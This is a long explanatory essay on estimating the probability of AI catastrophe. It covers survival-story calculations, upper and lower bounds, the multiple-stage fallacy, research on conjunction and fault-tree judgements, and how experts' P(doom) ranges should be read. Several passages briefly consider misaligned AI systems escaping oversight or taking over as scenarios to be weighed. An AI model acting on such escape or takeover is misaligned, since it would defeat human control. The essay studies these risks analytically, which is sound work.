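An estimator who knows nothing about the four stories might answer 50% for each, which gives a P(doom) of 6.25%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that this is too low. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and he thinks that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. He therefore assumes that half of oversight methods depend on aligned AI and are lost if alignment has failed. This lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25% and raises P(doom) to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. Grossi adds that banning powerful AI is itself a crude method of oversight, which is also unavailable if the ban has failed. Dividing oversight into three equal parts and keeping only the one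 that needs neither aligned AI nor a ban gives 10.4%.

Grossi's exact figures are inconsistent because he also assumes that aligned AI would guarantee successful oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance, oversight must then have at least a 50% chance from aligned AI alone, but his equal division leaves only 25% for it. Still, he is right that the calculation needs the chance that oversight works in a future where people have already tried and failed to align AI, rather than the chance that it works in general. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the two stories share some problems, since an AI in conflict with humanity would be both misaligned and harder to control.

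Efforts to make one survival story succeed can change the chances of another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and by 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The technology made oversight work in 2030 but prevented the accident that might have led to a ban.

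Grossi describes a similar problem with attempts at a ban. Governments might cut funding for AI research but fail to stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling it. Suppose a campaign raises the moderate optimist's chance of a ban from 50% to 60%. If nothing else changes, P(doom) falls from 6.25% to 5%. But if the campaign also lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 30% in futures where the ban fails, P(doom) rises to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 7%. Anyone who uses the formula to compare policies must therefore reconsider every later probability after changing an earlier one.

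### Dung's upper and lower bounds

Leonard Dung, whose own five-premise argument starts from destruction, welcomed the new method but pointed out in a commentary that anyone who overlooks a way to survive will get too high a P(doom). His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems. They keep getting more powerful, so there is no plateau, and many or all of them are misaligned. Some have escaped control completely, so there is no oversight in the ordinary sense either. Humanity survives because the others might stop any system that tried to take over. Dung compares this to the present, when no single person can cause an existential catastrophe and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to coordinate.

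Cappelen and colleagues had classified such worlds as an unusual kind of oversight. Dung answers that an estimator can overlook a scenario even when the definition includes it. If nobody considered these worlds when choosing a probability for oversight, that probability is too low. He rejects a catch-all story for "everything else" for the same reason, because it would complete the list but give the estimator nothing concrete to judge.

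Grossi shows how arbitrary a catch-all's probability can be. Adding a catch-all with a 50% chance of success halves the moderate optimist's P(doom) to 3.1%. If the estimator then discovers that the catch-all contains four separate stories and gives each a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to 0.4%. Most of this drop comes from giving each story the same 50% that the whole catch-all had. Together, the four stories have a 94% chance of saving humanity, and learning that there are four isn't a good reason to raise the original 50% that far. But Grossi is right that there was little reason to choose 50% in the first place.

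Methods that start from destruction have the opposite weakness. An estimator who adds up several destruction stories may still miss some, and so get too low a P(doom). Dung therefore treats the total from destruction stories as a lower bound and the product from survival stories as an upper bound, and recommends using both.

Suppose someone's destruction stories add up to 8% and their survival stories leave a 30% chance of doom. Their P(doom) should then lie between 8% and 30%. Thinking of another route to catastrophe might raise the lower bound to 11%, and thinking of another way to survive might reduce the upper bound to 24%. Neither list has to be complete, so the estimator can consider many specific scenarios instead of a few vague ones meant to cover everything. If the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

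### The reply on competing AI systems

Cappelen and colleagues accept worlds with many competing AI systems as a fifth survival story. If this story had a 50% chance of success when the other four failed, it would halve the moderate optimist's P(doom) to 3.1%. They give no figure of their own because they find it hard to tell whether many superintelligent systems would be safer than one.

In their simplest model, many superintelligent AIs are safer than one. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity is sure to survive with about half of the available resources. Most people would prefer that to a 50% chance of getting everything. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity.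 Aligned systems might also be less capable than misaligned ones, which would weaken their bargaining position.

This model doesn't cover the hardest version of Dung's example, in which every system is misaligned and humanity survives only because the systems restrain one another. No system in that world would bargain for people's share of the resources.

Cappelen and colleagues also agree that, in principle, their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

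The comparison relies on people's long experience of missed parties, but nobody has comparable experience of surviving superintelligence. Earlier lists of AI scenarios probably left out a lot, judging by the high share that researchers gave to "other scenarios" in the 2021 survey. That survey covered ways to fail rather than survive, but it still gives reason to doubt that four or five stories cover nearly everything.

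Adding a missing story lowers a high estimate by more percentage points than a low one. If an overlooked story would come true in a tenth of the futures where the listed ones fail, including it lowers any P(doom) by a tenth of its value. The moderate optimist's figure falls from 6.25% to about 5.6%, and the pessimist's from 65.6% to about 59%.

### When the bounds fail

Dung's bounds hold only if the probabilities behind them are sound. If the evidence supports only a 50% chance for each story, the reasonable figure is 6.25%, which is 625 times the strong optimist's 0.01%, so 0.01% isn't an upper bound. Similarly, the 44% that Kokotajlo's answers to Carlsmith imply is a lower bound only for someone who accepts those answers.

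The upper bound can also fail because an estimator treats a future as safe when it isn't. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh, 2025) raises this possibility for the technical plateau, drawing on a distinction from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The distinction is between decisive risks, which come from a single abrupt event such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which grow through many smaller, connected disruptions until society can no longer recover from a shock.

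Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their reserves for years without serious trouble because a bank that runs short can borrow from others. Then a shock brings many of them down together. AI could weaken economies, governments and armed forces in a similar way even if no single system were extremely powerful, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. She adds that some accumulative risks cause few visible accidents before the tipping point, which makes it less likely that an accident will lead to a ban in time.

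The moderate optimist's upper bound of 6.25% for P(doom) would be too low if accumulated damage destroyed humanity in 10% of the futures with a technical plateau. Those futures make up half the total, so the damage would add 5 percentage points and bring P(doom) to 11.25%, even if the optimist were right about everything else.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that these futures don't count as technical plateaus, because an AI that drives humanity to extinction over several centuries was powerful enough to threaten its survival. Their definition keeps the formula correct, but the estimator must then adjust more than one input. Lowering the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 45% and leaving the rest at 50% gives only 6.9%, when the right answer is 11.25%. The estimator must also lower the later stories' chances, because the futures without a plateau now include some in which none of those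 stories comes true.

Vredenburgh also wants doom to include a future in which AI takes so many resources that people survive with unacceptably low wellbeing. Adding that outcome can only raise P(doom). Cappelen and colleagues suspect the increase would be small, because a competition for resources that pushed people down to subsistence would probably push them below it and into extinction, which the original definition already covers.

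Differences in definition also complicate Dung's test. Suppose someone uses Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound and gets an upper bound of 3% from the four survival stories. Carlsmith could count futures in which people permanently lose only political control, which Cappelen and colleagues leave out of doom. If such futures made up more than 2 of Carlsmith's 5 percentage points, both estimates could be right. The estimates' different deadlines don't explain the conflict, because any catastrophe by 2070 also falls within the next few thousand years.

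## How splitting a question into steps can distort the answer

Estimators usually end by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, whether they start from destruction or survival. The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so correct inputs always give a correct product. A staged estimate goes wrong when the probabilities are wrong or when the steps describe a narrower event than the one in question.

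### Steps that share a cause

Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, and each is much more likely if alignment is hard. There is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each failure has a 90% chance of happening. There is a 70% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 10% chance. Taken on its own, each failure has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. Multiplying the three probabilities together gives about 4%.

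That answer is far too low. If the failures are otherwise independent, the probability of all three is:

0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.2187 + 0.0007 = 0.22

The chain rule gives the same 22% when each failure's probability is conditional on the failures before it. The first failure raises the probability that alignment is hard from 30% to 79%, so the second failure has a 74% chance rather than 34%. If the second failure also happens, the probability that alignment is hard rises to 97%, and the third failure has an 88% chance. The product is 0.34 × 0.74 × 0.88, or 22%.

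Someone who knows to raise the later probabilities may still raise them too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe a problem about an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour and one-third another. A person who draws 12 red balls and 8 white ones should give odds of 16 to 1 that red is the more common colour. In problems like this, people usually give odds much less extreme than the correct ones. An estimator who made the same mistake with the three failures, and raised the later probabilities only to 50% and 60%, would get 10%, less than half the right answer.

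Ignoring a shared cause instead makes the estimate too high when any one failure is enough for catastrophe, as with misuse and misalignment in Bengio's formula. With the same numbers, treating the three failures as independent gives a P(doom) of 71%, but the correct figure is 49%.

Multiplying the overall probabilities of two steps gives too high a result when the first step makes the second less likely. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 50% chance of happening, and a later AI takeover has an 80% chance without the accident but only a 20% chance after it, because governments respond. The overall chance of a takeover is then 50%. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives a 25% chance of an accident followed by a takeover, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

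### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, for an overall chance of at most 0.5⁶, or a little under 2%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, uses this forecast as its main example. The fallacy is to list many stages, give each too low a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a tiny number. This can make almost any claim look unlikely, including claims that turn out to be true.

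By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported that Silver wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the nomination alone doesn't prove that the original forecast was bad, as Arbital accepts. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that it was. Silver had probably judged the last two stages by how Trump looked in August rather than how he would look after winning primaries. The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver, because traders in March also knew the latest polls and which rivals were left.

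Correcting the last two stages wouldn't have been enough to make Trump a serious contender. Four stages at 50% each, followed by a 75% chance of getting through the last two, give 4.7%. To reach even 20%, Silver would also have needed to give Trump about a 72% chance at each of the first four stages. The 4.7% is close to the 5% that Silver said he had initially given Trump, according to The Washington Times (2016), though Gizmodo dates his 2% estimate to a podcast on 5 August.

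Arbital also attributes the distortion to people's reluctance to use extreme probabilities. Suppose an outcome requires twenty steps, and each has a 98% chance given the earlier ones. The outcome has a 67% chance, but someone who never goes above 90%, for fear of sounding overconfident, gets 12%. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this. In March 2016, the market's 75% corresponded to roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that the convention would then nominate him. Those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, according to Arbital.

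The remaining error is to treat a step as necessary when the outcome can be reached without it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a convention fight. If three steps each have a 60% chance, multiplying them gives 22%. But if the third step can still be reached in half the cases where the second fails, the second should count as 80%, and the total rises to 29%.

All three errors make the product too low, and a sceptic who wants a low number can make it even lower by adding stages. Yudkowsky, quoted on Arbital, calls this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should use it.

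### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith knew about the fallacy when he chose his six premises, and he acknowledged much the same biases. But he replied that using very few premises, or none, can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. A person asked only how likely AI is to disempower humanity by 2070 might say 30% without noticing that this requires people to build dangerous systems, release them and fail to stop them. He added that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some events do depend on many conditions.

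His reply addresses Yudkowsky's general advice but not the specific errors. Trump did have to get through the early contests, and a forecaster who ignored them would have missed something important. Silver's error was giving the later stages probabilities that didn't fit a world in which Trump had already won the earlier ones.

Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument to see whether its form affects the answer. One version is the three-premise argument that also gives about 5%. Another turns those premises round, so that each describes a way for humanity to be fine:

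- There is a 35% chance that the dangerous kind of system won't be feasible by 2070.
- If it is feasible, there is a 65% chance that safe versions won't be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy.
- If they are much harder to build, there is an 80% chance that the unsafe ones still won't disempower people on a catastrophic scale.

These contribute 35%, 42% and 18%, a total of 95%, which leaves the same 5% for catastrophe. Showing the positive version first to someone who doesn't know that total would better test whether the form matters. Carlsmith also thought it might be useful to expand the argument into many more premises, to expose conditions hidden in the existing six, but he didn't try it.

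Carlsmith wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. Other estimators can use this test to check whether their premises leave out routes to catastrophe. If someone would be nearly as worried after learning that a premise was false, they don't think catastrophe depends much on it, and multiplying by its probability will make their total too low.

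### What experiments found about chains and lists

Psychologists studied how people judge compound events long before anyone split the question of AI catastrophe into steps. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), participants chose between two gambles, one on a single event and the other on an event made up of several simpler ones. Their choices suggested that people's estimates of a compound event's probability are pulled towards the probabilities of its parts. This makes a conjunction, in which every part must happen, seem more likely than it is, and a disjunction, in which one part is enough, seem less likely than it is.

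For example, if 90% of the balls in a bag are red, drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the ball each time, sounds like a good bet, but its probability is only 48% (0.9⁷). If 10% are red, drawing red at least once in seven tries sounds like a poor bet, but its probability is 52%.

People who overrate conjunctions can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes conjunctions look too improbable, because the two errors arise at different points. People overrate a conjunction when they judge it as a whole. If they instead multiply the probabilities of its steps, they avoid that error but may still give each step too low a probability, which makes the product too low.

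van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's point might help explain why people don't multiply along a chain. In everyday life the steps are rarely independent. A burglar who has opened nine locks is probably good at opening locks, so a high chance for the tenth is sensible. The same habit would mislead people in an experiment where the events really were independent. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another, and her results suggested that people use different strategies for different problems. No single correction will therefore work for every estimate.

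#### Leaving branches out

Lists cause different errors. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. In one experiment, experienced mechanics saw a full tree whose seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The researchers asked them to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and divide them among the branches. Another group of mechanics saw a tree with three of the main branches missing.

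The cars that belonged to the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems", so if those branches had accounted for 40 of the 100 cars, that category should have grown by 40. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully.

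Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). All three could affect a reader of an AI risk estimate. Someone who studies Growiec and Prettner's tree, which has no branch for misuse, will probably add too little probability for it, and a reader of four survival stories will probably give too little probability to a fifth.

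How a tree divides its contents into branches also matters. Fischhoff and colleagues reported that people thought a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree without splitting a branch in this way had only small effects.

#### Unpacking a description

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposed, as a general explanation of such results, that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" describes the same event as "death from natural causes", but people give the longer description a higher probability. Listing specific cases in this way is called unpacking. People judge a possibility more likely when it is unpacked and less likely when the alternative is unpacked.

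When people separately estimate the probabilities of several parts of a possibility, those estimates tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. The excess is smaller if they estimate frequencies, such as the number of cases out of 100, instead of probabilities. If they judge only a claim and its negation, the two estimates tend to add up to 100%.

Hints in the wording don't fully explain why longer descriptions get higher estimates. Participants might assume that cancer is common because the researcher mentioned it, so Tversky and Koehler tested a question that gave no such hint. They asked what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, and used the last digit of each participant's own phone number as that number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

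The effect also applies to good outcomes. Later researchers found that listing the ways a patient might survive raises people's estimates of the chance of survival. Someone's P(doom) could therefore rise after they read a long list of ways AI could destroy humanity, or fall after they read a long list of ways humanity could survive, even if they learned nothing new. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate was higher for catastrophe from loss of control than for catastrophe from AI of any kind, which fits this pattern.

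A preference for moderate probabilities can make a chain of likely steps look too improbable and a list of unlikely alternatives look too probable. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point about alternatives. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of 5%. Someone who finds 0.5% absurdly precise and writes 2% for each route gets 20%, four times the true total.

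The experiments don't show how large any of these errors are in estimates of AI risk. The events in Bar-Hillel's gambles had known probabilities, and anyone can count how often each kind of fault makes a car break down. Nobody has a correct P(doom) to compare with people's answers. But the experiments make it unreasonable to assume that splitting a question always shifts the answer in the same direction.

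### A test case with ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) raises all of these problems, although it concerns technology rather than doom. They defined transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly any human task cheaply. This excludes very expensive superhuman systems and cheap systems with uneven abilities. They listed ten necessary steps, gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

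Four of the ten account for most of the reduction:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn quickly enough, without decades of trial and error | 40% |
| Running an AI that matches a human worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Production of chips and power increases massively | 46% |

These multiply to 1.8%. The other six, which include building cheap robots and avoiding disruption from war, regulation or a pandemic, must have a combined probability of about 23% to bring the overall probability to 0.4%.

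#### Whether the steps are really separate

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the steps were correlated. Cheaper AI and a huge increase in chip production, for example, tend to go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that they had already allowed for this. Their 46% estimate for chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would have been much lower otherwise. They also discussed the multiple-stage fallacy in the paper. Their reply is sound in principle, but people can use conditional probabilities and still adjust them too little, as in the example of hard and easy alignment.

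Another reader called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", arguing that success in one area can make up for failure in another. If algorithms turn out to be far more efficient than the brain, for example, AI can be cheap without much better chips. The reader compared the method to adding five quantities that vary randomly around their averages. The total has a 50% chance of being above its average, but someone who assumes that all five quantities must be above average would put that chance at 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

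Sanders replied that he and his co-author hadn't assumed that AI could be no better than the brain, and that their conditional probabilities dealt with the problem. The critic had already conceded that the paper's discussion of costs considered much more efficient AI. So the calculation is logically valid, and the dispute is over whether 16% gives enough weight to unusually efficient algorithms, which the ten numbers alone can't settle.

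The exchange about learning speed raised the possibility that the steps left out a route to AGI. The critic pointed out that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI system and combine what they learn. Sanders answered that this works well for games, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but not for tasks in the physical world. He wrote that self-driving cars were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite huge investment. But he accepted that an AI might first become excellent at AI research, then use that skill to learn everything else quickly. Christiano considered this the bigger disagreement, because he thought automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI.

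If AI can automate research, many later steps would become more likely together, because automated research could lead to better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots. An estimator would then do better to consider the cases with and without automated research separately, as in the example of hard and easy alignment, than to imagine its effect on each step in turn.

When the algorithms arrive also affects several steps at once. Sanders noted that if people developed AGI in 2038, they would have only a few years to train it for nearly every human task. If they developed it in 2030, they would have more than a decade, and a war or pandemic in the late 2030s might come too late to stop them. Learning that AI systems had been trained in time should make an early date more likely, which should make the later steps more likely too.

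#### Doubt about each step, confidence about the whole

Sanders thought the critic was more confident than he and Allyn-Feuer were, because their 0.4% came from being quite uncertain about each step. But someone who gives an event a 0.4% chance is 99.6% sure that it won't happen. Answering "fifty-fifty" to ten questions and multiplying the answers gives about 0.1%, so a person who knew nothing about any of the steps would end up even more certain than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Uncertainty about each step justifies confidence about the total only if the steps really are ten separate obstacles.

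They also wrote that a total above 10% seemed to need probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". Ten steps at 79% each give a total of about 10%, and ten at 93% each give about 50%. The steps can differ, as long as their geometric mean is the same. People regularly give probabilities like these to things they expect to happen. Arbital warns about reluctance to assign such high probabilities, and here that reluctance directly lowers the total.

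#### How the steps look in 2026

AI systems now write much of the code at leading AI companies and carry out some of their research, so a 40% chance that nobody will find the necessary algorithms in the next 17 years looks too high. The 40% estimate for fast learning looks low, because this progress makes the route through AI research that Sanders accepted in 2023 more plausible. Companies are also spending far more on chips and data centres, which supports a higher figure than 46%.

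The cost step is harder to judge. For many computer tasks, AI already costs much less than a person at $25 an hour, but the step concerns AI that can do nearly everything a person can. The lack of cheap, capable robots is still a serious obstacle to meeting such a strict definition, and a war could interrupt the supply of chips.

Even if all four steps in the table were certain, the other six would limit the overall probability to 23%. Someone who has become more optimistic about the software would also need to revise most of those six, because software that arrives early affects the robots and leaves less time for wars and pandemics to interfere.

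None of this shows that transformative AGI by 2043 is likely. The 0.4% is also unsuitable as the first factor in a P(doom) estimate, because AI could be dangerous without being cheap or good at physical work. The systems in Carlsmith's premises, for example, need not be either.

### Checking a staged estimate

An estimator can test how much the number of steps affects the answer by splitting or merging steps. Suppose someone gives a step a probability of 80% and then splits it into two parts. The probabilities of the parts must multiply to 80%, so each must be about 89% if they are equal. If the person gives each part 80% instead, the total falls to 64%, even though they have learned nothing new. Both tests work best when different people estimate the different versions, because anyone who has seen the original total can adjust their answers to match it.

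Estimating the probability that the outcome won't happen is a useful check because it makes extreme confidence easier to notice. Someone who is comfortable with a 0.4% chance that ten steps all succeed may hesitate to give 99.6% to at least one failing. The estimator can then consider which steps would probably fail by dividing 100 imagined futures among the possible failures and the case in which every step succeeds. Using counts should reduce the excess that Tversky and Koehler found. But listing the failures spells out the ways to avoid the outcome, which makes the outcome seem less likely, so the estimator should describe the routes to it in as much detail.

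It also helps to write down a direct judgement before multiplying the steps. Suppose the direct judgement is 20% and the product is 4%. The estimator can imagine several futures in which the catastrophe has happened and check whether every premise is true in each. If a premise is often false, the steps have left out a route to catastrophe. If the premises are all true, the estimator can recheck the conditional probabilities by asking what each earlier step would have revealed about the later ones. If neither check finds a mistake, the 20% may be what needs to change, because people tend to overrate conjunctions when they judge them whole. Averaging the two figures to 12% would hide which of these errors had occurred.

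## Why many estimates are given as ranges

An estimator who gets 4% by multiplying steps and 20% by direct judgement might report both, as "4 to 20%". Many well-known people have also given ranges. Lists of P(doom) figures give 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic; 5–50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson; and 10–25% for Amodei.

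These five people's own words suggest that they meant quite different things by their ranges. Even Karnofsky and Leike, who are listed with the same range, weren't making the same claim. In a list, the ranges resemble the margin of error in an opinion poll, but none of the five had a sample, which a pollster needs to calculate that margin and attach a confidence level to it, usually 95%.

### Several questions answered at once

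Aaronson gave his estimate of 5–50% in a 2026 interview and said it depended on the definition of doom. He was counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. Someone with an exact probability for each definition could still give a range like this. The 5% presumably corresponds to the strictest definition he had in mind.

In 2023 Aaronson gave a 2% chance to a narrower event, which AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* records as the generative AI race playing "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". The figures alone don't show whether his later estimate is higher because he became more worried or mostly because the question was broader.

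Assumptions about what people will do can produce a wide range. In 2019 Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without safety efforts, 30–40% with middling efforts and 10–20% with the best efforts. A single range of 10–70% would hide the fact that most of the spread comes from how much effort people make, since each of his three ranges is only ten points wide.

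*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends giving a separate probability for each response that society could choose. It calls a single probability "defeatist". Some people have a high P(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. If everyone mistook the second group for the first, people might give up on preventing an avoidable catastrophe.

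Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is harder to interpret. The top figure is the chance he gave Axios in 2025 that things would go "really, really badly", a description with no date or condition. The 10% might be an older estimate, an estimate for a narrower outcome, or just the low end of a guess.

### Uncertain inputs

A range can also come from putting low and high values through the same calculation. Replying to comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith gave a range of 0.1% to 40% around his 5% estimate. Giving all six premises a probability of 32% produces the lower end, and giving them all 86% produces the upper end.

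How likely the two ends of the range are depends on whether the errors in the premises are correlated. Suppose the correct probability for each premise is equally likely to be 32% or 86%, independently of the others. All six are 32% in one of the 64 possible combinations, and all six are 86% in another. The average estimate across the 64 combinations is about 4%, close to Carlsmith's own figure. But if one underlying mistake affects every premise, such as misjudging how hard AI is to control, the extremes become much more likely.

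Carlsmith's range therefore shows how much the answer changes when the inputs change. It doesn't mean that the right answer has, say, a 90% chance of lying between 0.1% and 40%. The gap between Dung's lower and upper bounds instead comes from scenarios that the estimator has overlooked, so it would remain even if every input were exact.

### Credences that don't stay still

Christiano warned readers of his 2023 list that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes the number changed because he had considered new evidence, but normally it just drifted. AI Impacts notes that Carlsmith, Grace, Soares and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made similar remarks, or said that their figures were quick or unfinished.

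One reader suggested that Christiano treat each day's answer as a random draw around a "true" credence, and publish either the average or a range containing 90% of the draws. This assumes that he has a stable credence, but he describes his numbers as an imprecise way of expressing what he believes, which doesn't show that he has one. Shear's estimates of 5% on good days and 50% on bad ones are even harder to explain as random variation around a single credence. He may have two ways of looking at the same evidence, and an average of the two might match neither.

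A range that reflects how a person's estimate varies with their mood may not include their later estimates. The researcher Stuart Armstrong gave 33–50% in 2014 and 5–30% in 2020, ranges that do not overlap. The wording of the question had changed, but the later version also covered losses short of extinction, which by itself should have raised his estimate.

Exact figures are no more stable than ranges. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains that his estimate was 3.38% just over a year earlier. New considerations raised it by about 14 percentage points, so the decimal places in the first estimate gave readers very little information about what he would soon believe.

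### One's own reasoning and other people's opinions

Hinton gave two figures in June 2024, more than 50% on his own reasoning and 10–20% after weighing other people's opinions, which could easily be mistaken for the ends of a range. If Anyone Builds It quotes only the higher figure and Axios only the lower. Both quote him fairly, but readers of the book will think his estimate is several times higher than readers of Axios will.

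The two figures differ because in one of them he deferred to people who disagreed with him. Combining them as "10% to over 50%" would wrongly suggest that he was unsure where between them the answer lay.

An invented calculation shows how much deference this takes. Suppose Hinton's own figure was 55%, and that he took other people's to be 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. To reach 15% by a weighted average, he would have to give his own reasoning a weight of one-fifth:

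0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 5% = 15%

Someone collecting independent opinions needs the 55%, but someone who wants to know how Hinton would bet needs the 15%.

Hinton told the BBC, in a remark quoted by Harford, that 10% is "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. This is different from giving an estimate, because a person can call a figure reasonable without adopting it. The remark is consistent with either of his 2024 figures and doesn't replace them.

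### Which confidence is unreasonable

Karnofsky's 10–90% range also describes what other people may reasonably believe. In August 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was highly confident that AI takeover would or wouldn't happen, meaning anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. He didn't say that his own credence was spread over the whole range, and a list from March 2023 gives his estimate on a somewhat related question as 50%.

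Karnofsky's 10–90% range also applies only if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He was writing about a "nearcast", a method he explains on his blog, Cold Takes, which assumes this situation and asks what would happen then, instead of forecasting a distant future. The range still leaves out many people's estimates, since he notes elsewhere on the blog that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI run from about 1% to about 99%.

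In 2023, Kokotajlo said in one sentence that he thought doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were being "very unreasonable". If he had given only the second half, someone compiling a list of estimates might have recorded his as "20–100%", and readers would not have seen his own estimate of 70%, which is more informative.

In a 2023 interview with Leike, the interviewer said he hadn't spent much time pinning down his own P(doom), but guessed it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too." Leike may have had a more precise credence within that range that he hadn't worked out, or he may have thought the evidence didn't justify a narrower range. He may also have agreed with Karnofsky about other people's confidence. His answer shows only that he considered neither doom nor survival close to certain.

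Legg was more clearly expressing ignorance. In 2011 an interviewer asked him about the chance of human extinction caused by badly done AI within a year of something like human-level AI. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he said. "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." He seems to have meant the two numbers as examples rather than limits, so we can't infer that he would have rejected 3% or 60%. At least one popular list wrongly dates the answer to 2025.

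### A probability of a probability

A person who can't choose between 10% and 90% might try putting probabilities on the two figures. Suppose they think it equally likely that "the real risk" is 10% and that it is 90%. By the law of total probability, their credence in doom is:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

Someone who describes their uncertainty as a distribution over probabilities of doom still has a single credence in doom, which is the distribution's average. That average determines which bets on doom they should accept. Irving, for example, first put the risk between 10% and 90%, then settled on the middle of that range.

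The spread of a range indicates how much new evidence could change the estimate, not how likely doom is. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss of either coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so a bet on heads is worth the same with either. If that toss lands heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the trick coin is certain to land heads again.

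Someone whose 50% P(doom) reflects uncertainty that evidence could resolve should expect good evidence to move it a long way, so research that might settle the matter is especially useful to them. But they can't expect it to move in a particular direction on average. If they expected further reading to raise their figure on average, they should raise it now.

A reader of Christiano's list asked how far his probabilities would move if he reviewed everything already public and thought about it really hard. An answer such as "20%, and a month's work could easily take me to 10% or 40%" would be far more informative than "10–40%".

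### Credences with no single value

All of this assumes that the person has one precise credence. Some philosophers think people often don't, and sometimes shouldn't. They think a person can have an **imprecise credence**, a state of belief represented by a set or interval of probabilities instead of one number.

An imprecise credence is often pictured as a committee whose members each have a precise credence. The person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' figures for doom run from 10% to 90%, they agree that its probability is above 5% but not on whether it is above 50%. The members have no weights, so their figures can't be averaged, which distinguishes an imprecise credence from a probability of a probability.

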